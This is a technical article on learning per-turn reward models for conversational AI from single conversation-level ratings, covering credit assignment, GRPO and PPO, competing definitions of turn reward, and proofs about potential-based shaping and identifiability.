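# Learning Turn-Level Reward Models from Conversation-Level Labels

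## Background: one score for many turns

Turn-level reward modelling from conversation-level labels is a family of methods for training conversational AI systems on feedback that covers a whole conversation. Users typically give one rating at the end, but the usual training methods need a signal for each reply.

A *turn* is a user message and the assistant's reply to it. The *conversation score* is the single number a user gives the whole conversation, and a *turn reward* is a number given to one turn and used to train the assistant. A *decomposition* is any procedure that derives turn rewards from a conversation score. This is a case of what reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions mattered to a single result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 papers on credit assignment for language models alone, dated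 between January 2024 and July 2026.

### Why scores cover whole conversations

Rating a reply takes effort, and people seldom do it in the middle of another task. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google that shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every reply. The 372 developers in the sample produced about 36,000 turns and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. About 98% of their conversations contained no rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation, because the developers were working and had little reason to stop.

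An assistant can ask users for feedback instead of waiting for it, but people tire of being asked. Amazon's Alexa prompted users for feedback only at a controlled rate, because frequent requests add friction, according to *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020). In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also warn that direct requests can be disruptive, and look for feedback in what users write anyway. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) ran a telephone service for restaurant information. At the end of a call, their system asked whether the conversation had succeeded only if it could not predict the answer with confidence.

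A common compromise is to collect one rating at the end of a conversation. In the Alexa data behind *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), users rated each of 3,129 conversations from 1 to 5 when the session closed, and expert annotators rated the 20,167 turns. Other datasets have far more turns per conversation. CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, averages 31 minutes and 159 speaking turns per conversation, according to *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025). In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained on a single answer from the survey that followed each of these conversations, which was how positive or negative the participant had felt overall.

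Some results also do not exist yet when a turn ends. The tool-using agents in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) succeed or fail according to the state of a database after the last turn, so each conversation has one yes-or-no outcome. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a game in which an assistant must find out which of several shop items a user means. Each clarifying question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a right final answer adds 1, and a wrong one subtracts 1. A good question therefore lowers the reward on the turn when the assistant asks it, and its benefit appears only later, in the reward for the answer.

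Even the single score is often missing or unreliable. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that users in the Alexa Prize, a competition for social chatbots, left more than half of the conversations unrated and gave good ratings to some plainly bad ones. Scores may also depend more on later turns. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) regressed workers' final ratings on their turn-by-turn ratings and found generally larger weights for later turns. This could reflect a recency bias in the raters' memory, or late turns may matter more to how a conversation works out.

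### A booking in three turns

A small invented conversation makes the problem concrete.

| Turn | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Names the wrong city for a restaurant booking |
| 2 | Apologises and corrects the city |
| 3 | Confirms the booking |

The user scores the conversation 6 out of 10. The same conversation without the slip and its correction would have scored 7.

The detour therefore lowered the score by one point, and turns 1 and 2 together account for that drop in some proportion. In a real dataset, even the size of the drop would be unknown, because the training data would contain the transcript and the 6 but not the 7.

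### Policies, reward models and two update rules

The *policy* is the language model that writes the assistant's replies. At each turn it reads the *history*, which is everything said so far, and samples a reply from a probability distribution over possible replies. In reinforcement learning, each reply receives a reward, and an update rule changes the model's parameters to make high-reward replies more likely.

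Human raters cannot grade every reply that a model writes in training. A *reward model* stands in for them: it is a model that predicts a reward from a history and a reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe, usually shortened to RLHF, into three steps. Engineers train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect human preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the policy against that reward model. With $h$ for the history, $a$ for the reply and $r$ for the reward model, the last step looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

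$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(h,a)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so without the penalty, training would lead the policy to replies that the reward model scores incorrectly.

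This recipe treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. As Lambert points out, the reply in the standard setup has no influence on the next prompt. In a conversation it does, as when turn 2 exists because turn 1 got the city wrong. The reward model also normally learns from judgments of individual replies, which Lee and colleagues note are hard to obtain at scale for long conversations.

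Research on turn rewards often uses two update rules. Both apply an *advantage*, a measure of how much better an outcome was than expected, to tokens, the word pieces a language model uses to build text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the expected outcome with an additional network, the value function, which predicts the remaining reward at every token. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, say 20%, PPO stops adjusting it.

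Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function. The policy answers the same prompt several times, each output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

When the reward covers only the finished output, every token in output $i$ has the same advantage $A_i$.

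PPO can in principle treat the turns of one conversation differently. If the value function's prediction drops after the turn with the wrong city, the drop counts against that turn. But the value function has to learn its predictions from the same end-of-conversation scores, and according to Lambert, researchers have not established best practices for training a value function on top of a language model.

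### The same score for every turn

A simple way to extend GRPO to conversations is to treat the whole conversation as a single output and give every turn the same advantage. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains web-browsing agents this way, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy train their GRPO baseline the same way.

Suppose the policy holds the booking conversation four times from the same opening request, and the conversations score 6, 7, 4 and 3. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the conversation with the slip, which scored 6, has an advantage of (6 − 5)/1.58, or 0.63. Training then makes all three of its replies more likely, including the one with the wrong city. If the other three conversations had scored 7, 7 and 8, the same three replies would have had an advantage of −1.41, and training would have made the apology and the confirmation less likely along with the slip.

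*MTDrive* (2026) describes the same problem in a driving task that a model works through in several turns. When the turns share one score, a poor first turn gets too much credit and a good second turn gets too little. *MTDrive* solves this with an automatic scorer that grades the output of each turn separately. A user who gives one rating at the end of a conversation doesn't provide these separate scores, even though, as *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) notes, a conversation can contain both good and bad segments, so its rating doesn't apply equally to all of them. The problem is worse in longer tasks. Zhang gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then takes dozens of correct actions, which receive the same penalty as the mistake.

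Uniform credit is noisy, but on average it pushes the policy the right way. Over many bookings, conversations that open with the wrong city will score somewhat lower than those that open with the right one. A trace of this already appears in the first group of four, where the conversation that scored 7 has an advantage of 1.26, twice that of the conversation with the slip. But the averaging takes many conversations. For a rough estimate, suppose the score is a sum of contributions from $T$ turns that vary independently with equal variance. Each turn then accounts for $1/T$ of the variance in the score, which is a third for the booking and about 0.6% for a conversation of CANDOR's average length. The number of conversations needed to detect an effect of fixed size grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

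Real turns depend on one another, and some affect the score more than others. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience. If so, the score carries more information about those turns than calculated and less about the others, but it still does not identify which turns are the key ones.

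It is harder to establish how much the uniform default hurts performance in practice. In the shop game of Khebour and Krishnaswamy, GRPO gives a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation equal credit. On episodes that called for two questions, the GRPO-trained model asked exactly two and then named the right item 66% of the time. On episodes that called for three or more, where the limit was three questions, it asked exactly three and then named the right item 25% of the time. Their own method, BACE, which estimates the value of asking and of answering at each turn, reached 85% and 56%. Finer credit may not explain all of that gain, because BACE also leaves the language model frozen and shows it a running list of the items still possible. ArCHer, an older method that also estimates values turn by turn, did slightly worse than GRPO, at 62% and 20%. Better evidence comes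 from mathematics, where *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO performed better with a reward for each reasoning step than with a reward for the finished answer only. That result may not carry over to conversation, because a turn such as an apology can't be correct or incorrect in the way a reasoning step can.

### Early dialogue systems

Researchers were trying to spread a late reward over earlier turns before chatbots were built on large language models. Spoken dialogue systems of the 2010s commonly learned from a sparse signal, with −1 for every turn to keep conversations short and a large reward, often 20, if the task succeeded. In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks, which read a conversation turn by turn, to output a number at each turn so that the numbers added up to the conversation's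 total reward. They then used the outputs as a *potential*, a number attached to each history, and gave the policy a bonus equal to the change in potential from one turn to the next. Earlier work had proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Policies trained with the bonus learned faster, both with a simulated user and in the early phase of 400 conversations with paid participants. However, the networks' training totals were easier to learn from than a user's rating of 6 out of 10, because they came from simulated conversations with an objective check of task success. The companion paper *Learning from Real Users* (2015) used a network's prediction of success directly as the reward, and the resulting policy performed at least as well as one whose training relied on knowing the user's assigned task. Most such predictors were built for systems with a definite task.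 Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) surveyed the field in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* and found little work on conversations without one.

### Two questions about inferred rewards

The researcher has no correct set of turn rewards for the booking, so any decomposition of its 6 points is an inference. We can judge the inferred rewards by whether they are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what made the conversation better or worse, and by how well a policy trained on them performs. Turn rewards with visible errors may still train a good policy, and plausible ones may train a bad policy. For example, a generous reward for the apology in turn 2 looks reasonable by itself, but if training also credits each reply with the rewards of later turns, making the slip in turn 1 may earn more total reward than avoiding it.

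## What a reward for a single turn could mean

Whether a turn reward is faithful depends on what it is supposed to measure, and researchers use "reward" or "credit" for at least five quantities. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that most studies share an intuition of credit but measure it differently. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one number. The booking conversation is short enough to work out all five quantities by hand.

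### Five quantities with one name

A turn reward can be a *share* of the score. In a conversation of $T$ turns with score $S$, the shares $r_t$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = S.$$

The definition requires nothing else. For the booking, shares of 2, 2 and 2 qualify, and so do 0, 3 and 3.

A turn reward can also measure the *quality* of the turn, which a judge rates from the reply and the history, ignoring what happened next. The rubric in *SDiaReward* (2026), a paper on rewards for spoken dialogue, covers whether the final turn is appropriate, relevant and useful given the dialogue before it. A judge might give 2 out of 10 to the turn with the wrong city, and 9 each to the apology and the confirmation.

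The *difference* a turn made is the score minus the score that another reply in its place would have led to. In a simplified form of Zhang's definition,

$$\Delta_t(q) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(a_t) - S(a')\,], \qquad a' \sim q,$$

where $a_t$ is the assistant's actual reply and $a'$ is a replacement drawn from a stated distribution $q$. Both versions start from the same history and continue under the same rules. With the right city in turn 1 the booking would have scored 7 instead of 6, so turn 1 made a difference of −1. Suppose that repeating the wrong city in turn 2 would have led to a score of 2, and that ending without a confirmation in turn 3 would have led to a 5. The apology then made a difference of +4 and the confirmation +1.

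A fourth quantity is the *change in forecast*. Let the forecast $V(h)$ be the expected final score given the history $h$, assuming that the current policy writes the remaining replies. The change for turn $t$ is $V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$, where $h_t$ is the history at the end of that turn. Suppose the forecast is 6.6 at the start, 5.3 after the slip, 5.5 after the correction and 6.0 after the confirmation. The changes are −1.3, +0.2 and +0.5. The correction gets a small reward because this assistant usually corrects its slips, so the forecast after turn 1 already included a likely correction.

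Finally, a turn reward can be a *weight*, a non-negative number for how much a model drew on the turn when it predicted or explained the score. A model might give the three turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because the slip is the clearest evidence of a score below 7. Since weights are never negative, we can't tell from the 0.5 whether turn 1 helped or hurt, even if we multiply it by the score. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to pursue private goals in conversations such as negotiations. It multiplies a goal score by a weight between 0 and 1, so a harmful turn can at worst receive zero, the same as an irrelevant one.

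| Turn | Share (equal split) | Quality | Difference | Change in forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong city | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| 2. Apology and correction | 2 | 9 | +4 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3. Confirmation | 2 | 9 | +1 | +0.5 | 0.2 |
| Order, highest first | all level | 2 and 3 level, then 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

All of these numbers except the scores of 6 and 7 are assumptions, though ordinary ones. Each column ranks the turns differently. A developer who mistook the weights for rewards would reinforce the wrong city most strongly.

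### A difference needs a named replacement

The apology's +4 comes from comparing it with a repeated mistake. Suppose that a correction without an apology would have led to a score of 5.5, and that a correction with an offer to hold the table at once would have led to 6.5. The apology's contribution would then be +0.5 compared with the first alternative and −0.5 compared with the second. Even the sign depends on the alternative, so turn 2's contribution is undefined until we specify which alternative we are comparing it with.

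Courts face the same problem. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor and the case of Juanita, who took 80 mg a day for three years and developed diabetes. A court could ask whether she developed it because she took 80 mg rather than 40, or because she took the drug for three years rather than two. The answers can differ because each question compares what happened with a different alternative.

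*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that the choice of replacement action can greatly change how much credit each step receives. In its experiment, an agent in a small grid world fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When the replacement was a random action, the 13 steps received nearly equal credit, because one wrong step could spoil the plan. When the replacement came from a navigator that takes the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the navigator would have got wrong.

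Li and colleagues list three possible sources of replacements: random actions, a fixed reference policy and the policy in training. Random replies make a poor baseline for conversation because nearly any sensible turn seems valuable compared with nonsense, so the comparison hardly separates good replies from mediocre ones. Comparing a reply with ones from the policy in training shows whether it was better than what the assistant typically writes at that point.

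The definition must also specify what happens after the replacement. If we put the right city into turn 1 and keep the rest of the transcript, the assistant apologises in turn 2 for a mistake it never made. Zhang therefore includes in the definition both the policy that continues the conversation and the method of scoring it.

### Hard cases

When the assistant repairs its own mistake well, the repair has high quality and makes a large difference compared with repeating the mistake, but neither number reflects that the assistant caused the need for it. The changes in forecast do reflect this when added over both turns, since −1.3 for the mistake and +0.2 for the repair sum to −1.1. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models manage a user's emotions, includes repair scenes and starts scoring after the mistake. That is reasonable for testing repair skill, but it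 would be a poor rule for training on whole conversations, where the same policy makes the mistakes and repairs them, because the mistakes would go unpenalized.

Small talk can help a negotiation without directly advancing it because, as Yu and colleagues point out, some utterances build rapport or keep the other person engaged. A judge that scores utterances for relevance may rate these low. A forecast of the outcome will rise after them only if the forecaster can detect their value from the conversation so far. Otherwise, the forecast rises later, when the other person agrees to something. Researchers have tried to credit that gain to the earlier utterance. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) instructs its judge to predict the outcome of the entire conversation, not only the next turn. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026)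 trains assistants to ask users good questions. After each question, it samples several continuations from a prepared graph of conversations and averages their results. It then adds this average to a reward for the information the question brought in immediately.

Yu and colleagues also describe a misleading claim that wins a better deal in a negotiation. If the score measures whether the speaker reached the goal, the claim made a positive difference and raised the forecast, and it will probably get a positive share of the score too. Dividing the score more faithfully wouldn't fix this, because the score itself rewards the deception. A developer who wants honest negotiators has to judge honesty separately. A judge of quality can mark the claim down, but only if the rubric covers honesty.

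Now suppose the assistant recommends an excellent restaurant, a kitchen fire ruins the evening, and the user gives the conversation a 3. The quality of the recommendation is unchanged, but the shares must now add up to 3. In that particular conversation, naming any other restaurant would have been better, so the recommendation made a negative difference. The forecast rose after the recommendation and fell when the user reported the fire. A turn, as defined here, begins with the user's message, so the fall counts against the next turn, whose reply had nothing to do with the fire either. The remedy is to split the change in two and credit the reply only with the part that comes after the user's message:

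$$V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1}) = \underbrace{V(h_{t-1},u_t) - V(h_{t-1})}_{\text{news in the message } u_t} + \underbrace{V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1},u_t)}_{\text{effect of the reply}}.$$

The second part is the advantage from the previous section, applied to a whole reply.

The same split deals with a user who arrives in a bad mood. An angry first message lowers the forecast before the assistant has written anything, so the reply is judged only on what follows. Shares don't correct for the user's mood, because a furious user's 4 leaves fewer points to distribute than a cheerful user's 8, however well the assistant did. A weight may even be largest on the first turn, because the user's anger predicts the low score. Zhu and colleagues handle the problem by scoring progress. A simulated user has two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for willingness to engage. A conversation scores 0 if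 these end where they began, +1 if they reach a realistic target for that scene, and −1 if they reach a defined point of failure. Each turn is rewarded for the change it brings in the two numbers. This differs slightly from a change in forecast, because an honest reply can upset someone now and still improve the final result.

### Looking back and looking forward

In the kitchen fire example, the recommendation hurt the conversation that took place, but it was a good reply when judged from the moment the assistant made it. Papers disagree about which of these judgements a turn's reward should reflect. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes how an action affects future reward from how relevant the action was given the outcome, and treats the second as essentially the credit assignment question. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes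 the opposite side. It criticises SOTOPIA-RL for crediting an utterance with what it contributed to the observed result, because a reply that contributes little at the time may make later success possible. *SAVOIR* instead values a reply by the expected result of simulated continuations, and divides that value among the turns with a calculation from game theory.

The best argument for looking forward is that the policy has to choose its reply without information about the fire. Punishing good recommendations for fires teaches it nothing useful. The forward question is also easier to answer with data. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) uses the example of Ann, who has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In the example's trial, 30 of 100 people recover with aspirin and 12 of 100 without it, so aspirin raises her chance of recovery by 18 percentage points. If Ann takes the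 aspirin and recovers, it is harder to tell whether the aspirin was the cause. Of the 30 who recovered with it, as many as 12 might have recovered anyway, or none of them might have. The trial therefore puts the probability that aspirin caused her recovery anywhere between 60% and 100%. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't determine the exact probability, because nobody can observe Ann both with and without the aspirin on the same occasion.

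But the full conversation contains evidence that wasn't available when the assistant replied. For example, someone who has read the end of a negotiation knows which offer the other person accepted. Yu and colleagues tested whether this evidence helps by training one policy on labels that a language model assigned after reading the whole dialogue, and another on labels it assigned from the history alone. On hard scenarios, with goal completion scored from 0 to 10, the first policy scored 7.81 and the second scored 6.69. The policy before reinforcement learning had scored 6.76, so the history-only labels brought no improvement.

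Hindsight can also remove luck from the credit an action gets. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Alice plays football badly, but her team wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. A standard update reinforces everything Alice did. If the expected result takes account of Megan's skill, which became clear only during the game, the win is no surprise and Alice's play gets almost no credit. The paper proves that such a correction introduces no bias and makes the advantage estimate no noisier, provided that the later information is independent of the action being credited. Megan's skill meets this condition, but a user's angry reply usually doesn't, because the assistant may have provoked it.

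Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in a toy task where rewards depend on skill in one branch and on chance in the other. Their method, which compares each run with alternative versions of the same run, outperformed all the other methods when the rewards were very noisy, but several matched or beat it when there was no noise.

The evidence that forward-looking rewards train a better policy depends on which score is used for SOTOPIA-RL. On the same hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the conversation partner, Feng and colleagues report 6.68 for SOTOPIA-RL, 6.89 for expected values from simulated continuations, and 7.18 for their full method, SAVOIR. But the 6.68 comes from their own rerun of SOTOPIA-RL. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for it in that setting, which would put it ahead of expected values and only 0.01 behind SAVOIR. Feng and colleagues also asked five annotators which reward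 model gave more credit to utterances that contributed to the goal, and which better identified utterances that laid the groundwork for later success. The annotators preferred SAVOIR in 67.1% and 62.9% of comparisons, respectively, and SOTOPIA-RL in 15.7% of both, so SAVOIR also did well on the first, backward-looking question, although it was designed to look forward.

The two approaches are closer in practice than the dispute suggests, because the labels can use hindsight even when the reward model can't. In SOTOPIA-RL, the labels come from whole dialogues, but the reward model receives only the history and the reply. It minimises squared error, so it learns the average label over the different ways such conversations continued. A fire follows the recommendation in some conversations but not in most, and the average label reflects how good the recommendation is to make. If each label is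 the difference from a reply the policy would typically write, this average equals the effect of the reply in the equation above. Averaging doesn't remove bias in the labels, though. If the language model that assigns them gives a high score to every turn before a success, it will overrate whatever tends to occur in easy conversations.

### Which meaning suits which use

To learn why the user gave a finished conversation a 6, a developer needs the difference between the actual score and the score with a named replacement, such as the right city in turn 1. Forecasts of the final score are less informative here. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a task in which the first action settles the result, so every later action is optimal but has no effect. Knowing which actions are optimal is enough to act well in this task, but it doesn't identify the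 one that was necessary. The developer can still use weights to choose which turns to read first, and quality ratings to find replies that break a rule without affecting the score.

*One-turn training* trains each reply on its own turn reward alone, so that reward has to include everything the reply leads to later. It should measure how much better or worse the conversation is expected to turn out with this reply than with what the policy typically writes after the same history. This is equivalent to the reply's part of the change in the forecast of the outcome. Shares of the conversation's score work poorly as turn rewards, because a good reply receives less when the conversation contains many other good replies. Yu and colleagues compared shares with weights that didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The policy trained on shares scored 6.74, no better than before reinforcement learning,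 and the one trained on weights scored 7.21. The weights could work without a sign because GRPO supplies one by comparing each reply with others to the same history.

*Whole-conversation training* trains each reply on the total of the rewards from that turn to the end. Later rewards already include the later consequences, so the rewards should add up to the score, apart from a constant that no reply can change. Quality ratings don't add up this way. The booking with the slip gets 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 points, while a clean booking in two turns gets only 18. Differences don't either, because each one already includes consequences that later turns count again. Shares work, as long as each depends only on what had been said by the end of its turn. If a strong finish could raise an earlier turn's share, the last reply would lose credit for its own effect.

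Changes in forecast also pass. If the actual score is used as the last forecast, the changes add up to the score minus the starting forecast, a total of −0.6 for the booking. The change in forecast is the only one of the five quantities that suits both kinds of training, but it requires an accurate forecast after every turn, including turns whose effects appear only much later.

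## Why conversation scores do not determine turn rewards

The booking's three turn rewards must add up to 6, so they could be (2, 2, 2), (0, 0, 6) or (−2, 2, 6). The first splits the score evenly, the second gives all of it to the confirmation, and the third penalises the wrong city. More scored conversations would not help a developer choose between them, even if the developer knew the exact score of every conversation the assistant could ever hold.

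### The proof

Let $h_0$ be the empty history and $h_t$ the history after turn $t$. A history contains every turn so far, so only one sequence of turns leads to it, and the possible conversations form a tree. The root is $h_0$, each turn is a branch from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$, and a complete conversation is a path from the root to a leaf. Since $h_t$ includes turn $t$'s message and reply, we can write that turn's reward as $r(h_t)$.

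Two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ are *sum-equal* (the literature calls them return-equivalent) if their totals agree on every complete conversation. This happens exactly when some potential $\Phi$, a number for each history, is zero at the start and at the end of every complete conversation and satisfies

$$r'(h_t) = r(h_t) + \Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Suppose such a potential exists. When we add up the rewards of a conversation with $T$ turns, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

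$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'(h_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t) + \Phi(h_T) - \Phi(h_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t).$$

Now suppose instead that the totals agree, and define the potential as the running difference between the two reward functions:

$$\Phi(h_t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big[r'(h_s) - r(h_s)\big].$$

The potential is well defined because each history in the tree has only one path leading to it. With two paths, the same history could have two different values. The sum is empty at $h_0$, so the potential is zero there. At the end of a complete conversation, the potential equals the difference between the two totals, which is zero by assumption. The step from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$ adds the single term $r'(h_t) - r(h_t)$, which gives the equation we wanted.

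In the booking example, a potential of −2 after turn 1 and −4 after turn 2 changes the turn rewards from (2, 2, 2) to (0, 0, 6). A potential of −4 after both turns changes them to (−2, 2, 6). Any other pair of potentials would also keep the sum at 6, so the conversation score leaves two of the three turn rewards undetermined. In a conversation of $T$ turns, it leaves $T-1$ undetermined.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a version of this result for decision problems in general. Exact total rewards determine the reward function only up to a potential that is zero at the start, and they leave rewards in situations that never arise undetermined. The potential depends on the state, and in many problems different histories lead to the same state and must share one value. If the state of a conversation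 is its full history, each history can have its own value, so the ambiguity is as large as it can be.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whole-conversation training credits the reply in turn $t$ with all rewards from that turn to the end. For two sum-equal reward functions,

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r'(h_s) = \sum_{s=t}^{T} r(h_s) - \Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

The potential $\Phi(h_{t-1})$ depends only on what came before turn $t$, so it shifts the totals of all possible replies equally and does not change their ranking. The booking's rewards from turn 2 onwards sum to 4 under (2, 2, 2), 6 under (0, 0, 6) and 8 under (−2, 2, 6). The last of these gives the apology its highest total, but it would do the same for any other reply in its place.

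This is a special case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Adding the change in a potential to the rewards never alters which policies are optimal, whatever the environment, so in conversations this holds however users respond. Conversely, any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, can lead to a worse policy in some environment. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger with a bicycle experiment. Researchers rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1 and a step forward earns a bonus of 3, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.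 If the bonus is the change in a potential, the step back loses the 3. Rewarding an assistant for every correction without an equal penalty for every slip would similarly give it an incentive to make mistakes and then correct them.

The guarantee has three conditions. First, training must not discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, (2, 2, 2) is worth 5.42, (0, 0, 6) is worth 4.86 and (−2, 2, 6) is worth 4.66, so their totals are no longer equal. A discounted version of the theorem exists, but *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the potential must then use the same discount as the return. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) says that training on human feedback typically uses no discount. Second, conversations must be finite and end at a potential of zero. If training cuts them off at a turn limit where the potential is 5, the total for each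 conversation that reaches the limit includes 5 points that no user gave. Third, training must use the totals, because one-turn training drops the later rewards that would cancel the shift.

Turn rewards that add up to the same conversation score can still differ in how fast a policy learns from them. Klassen points out that if the potential equals the best achievable future reward, the remaining value to be learned is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. Su, Vandyke and colleagues exploited the freedom to choose among such rewards, using recurrent networks to speed up training for spoken dialogue systems.

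### A log contains much less

The proof assumed exact scores for all possible conversations. However, identical states rarely recur in free-form dialogue, as Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, so almost every logged conversation is unique. Each conversation gives one equation. If no history occurred twice, the Alexa data in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* would supply 3,129 equations for 20,167 unknown turn rewards, so 17,038 of the rewards could be chosen freely even if the ratings had no noise.

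Logged scores also don't constrain the totals of conversations outside the log. Two reward functions may give the same total to every logged conversation but different totals to a conversation that the new policy will hold. They are then not sum-equal, and training on them can produce different policies even if it uses only whole-conversation totals.

The usual way out is to assume that some turns are alike. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, where a learner sees only the sum of the rewards in an episode and the states and actions that occurred. They count how often each pair of state and action occurred in episode $k$, collect the counts in a vector $d_k$, and regress the totals $S_k$ on them:

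$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \big(d_k^{\top} r - S_k\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

This works if there are few pairs and they occur in varied combinations. Efroni and colleagues prove bounds on the learner's cumulative shortfall, but these bounds grow with the number of states. If every history is a separate state, there are more states than conversations, and the bounds are useless.

A short list of turn types doesn't guarantee an answer either. Suppose a log contains 1,000 clean bookings that average 7, and 1,000 bookings that average 6 in which the assistant named the wrong city and then corrected it. Let $x_{\text{slip}}$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ count the slips and corrections in a conversation, and fit

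$$S = 7 + w_{\text{slip}}\,x_{\text{slip}} + w_{\text{corr}}\,x_{\text{corr}}.$$

In the log, exactly one correction follows every slip, so the two counts are always equal and the model reduces to $S = 7 + (w_{\text{slip}} + w_{\text{corr}})\,x_{\text{slip}}$. The log therefore determines only that the weights sum to −1. The pairs $(w_{\text{slip}}, w_{\text{corr}}) = (-3, +2)$ and $(0, -1)$ fit equally well, but they predict different scores for conversations with unequal counts, which the log lacks.

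| Conversation | In the log? | Score predicted by (−3, +2) | Score predicted by (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean booking | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Slip, then correction | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Slip, no correction | No | 4 | 7 |
| Apology for a slip that never happened | No | 9 | 6 |

Training on (0, −1) discourages a policy from correcting its mistakes, while training on (−3, +2) encourages corrections but also needless apologies. Conversation scores can't show which pair is right because no two groups of conversations differ only in the correction. Statisticians call this collinearity, and more conversations of the same two kinds don't help. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes the general point that when only outcomes carry labels, a test of whether a step was right has to rely on a difference in outcomes.

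### What breaks the tie

*Varied data* can help separate the weight of a slip from the weight of its correction. If the assistant fails to correct 10 of the 1,000 slips, and those conversations average 4, the regression estimates −3 for the slip and +2 for the correction. But this split depends on only ten conversations, so it is imprecise. With a standard deviation of 2 points between ratings, the standard error is about 0.09 for the sum of the weights and 0.64 for the correction's weight. The ten conversations may also be unusual, for instance because the user hadn't noticed the slip. The estimate is right only if whether the assistant corrected itself was unrelated to anything else that affected the score. A developer could ensure this by varying the replies at random, but some users would then get worse ones.

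Scores for parts of conversations provide another kind of variation. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between fragments of any length determine the rewards of all possible steps, given unlimited data and a specific model of the raters' errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies feedback that is more detailed than one score per episode but less detailed than one per step. In the booking example, a score for the first two turns would determine the potential after turn 2, leaving only the potential after turn 1 undetermined. Users who leave early provide such scores unintentionally, but a developer who uses them has to assume that the users who stayed would have given the same score at that point.

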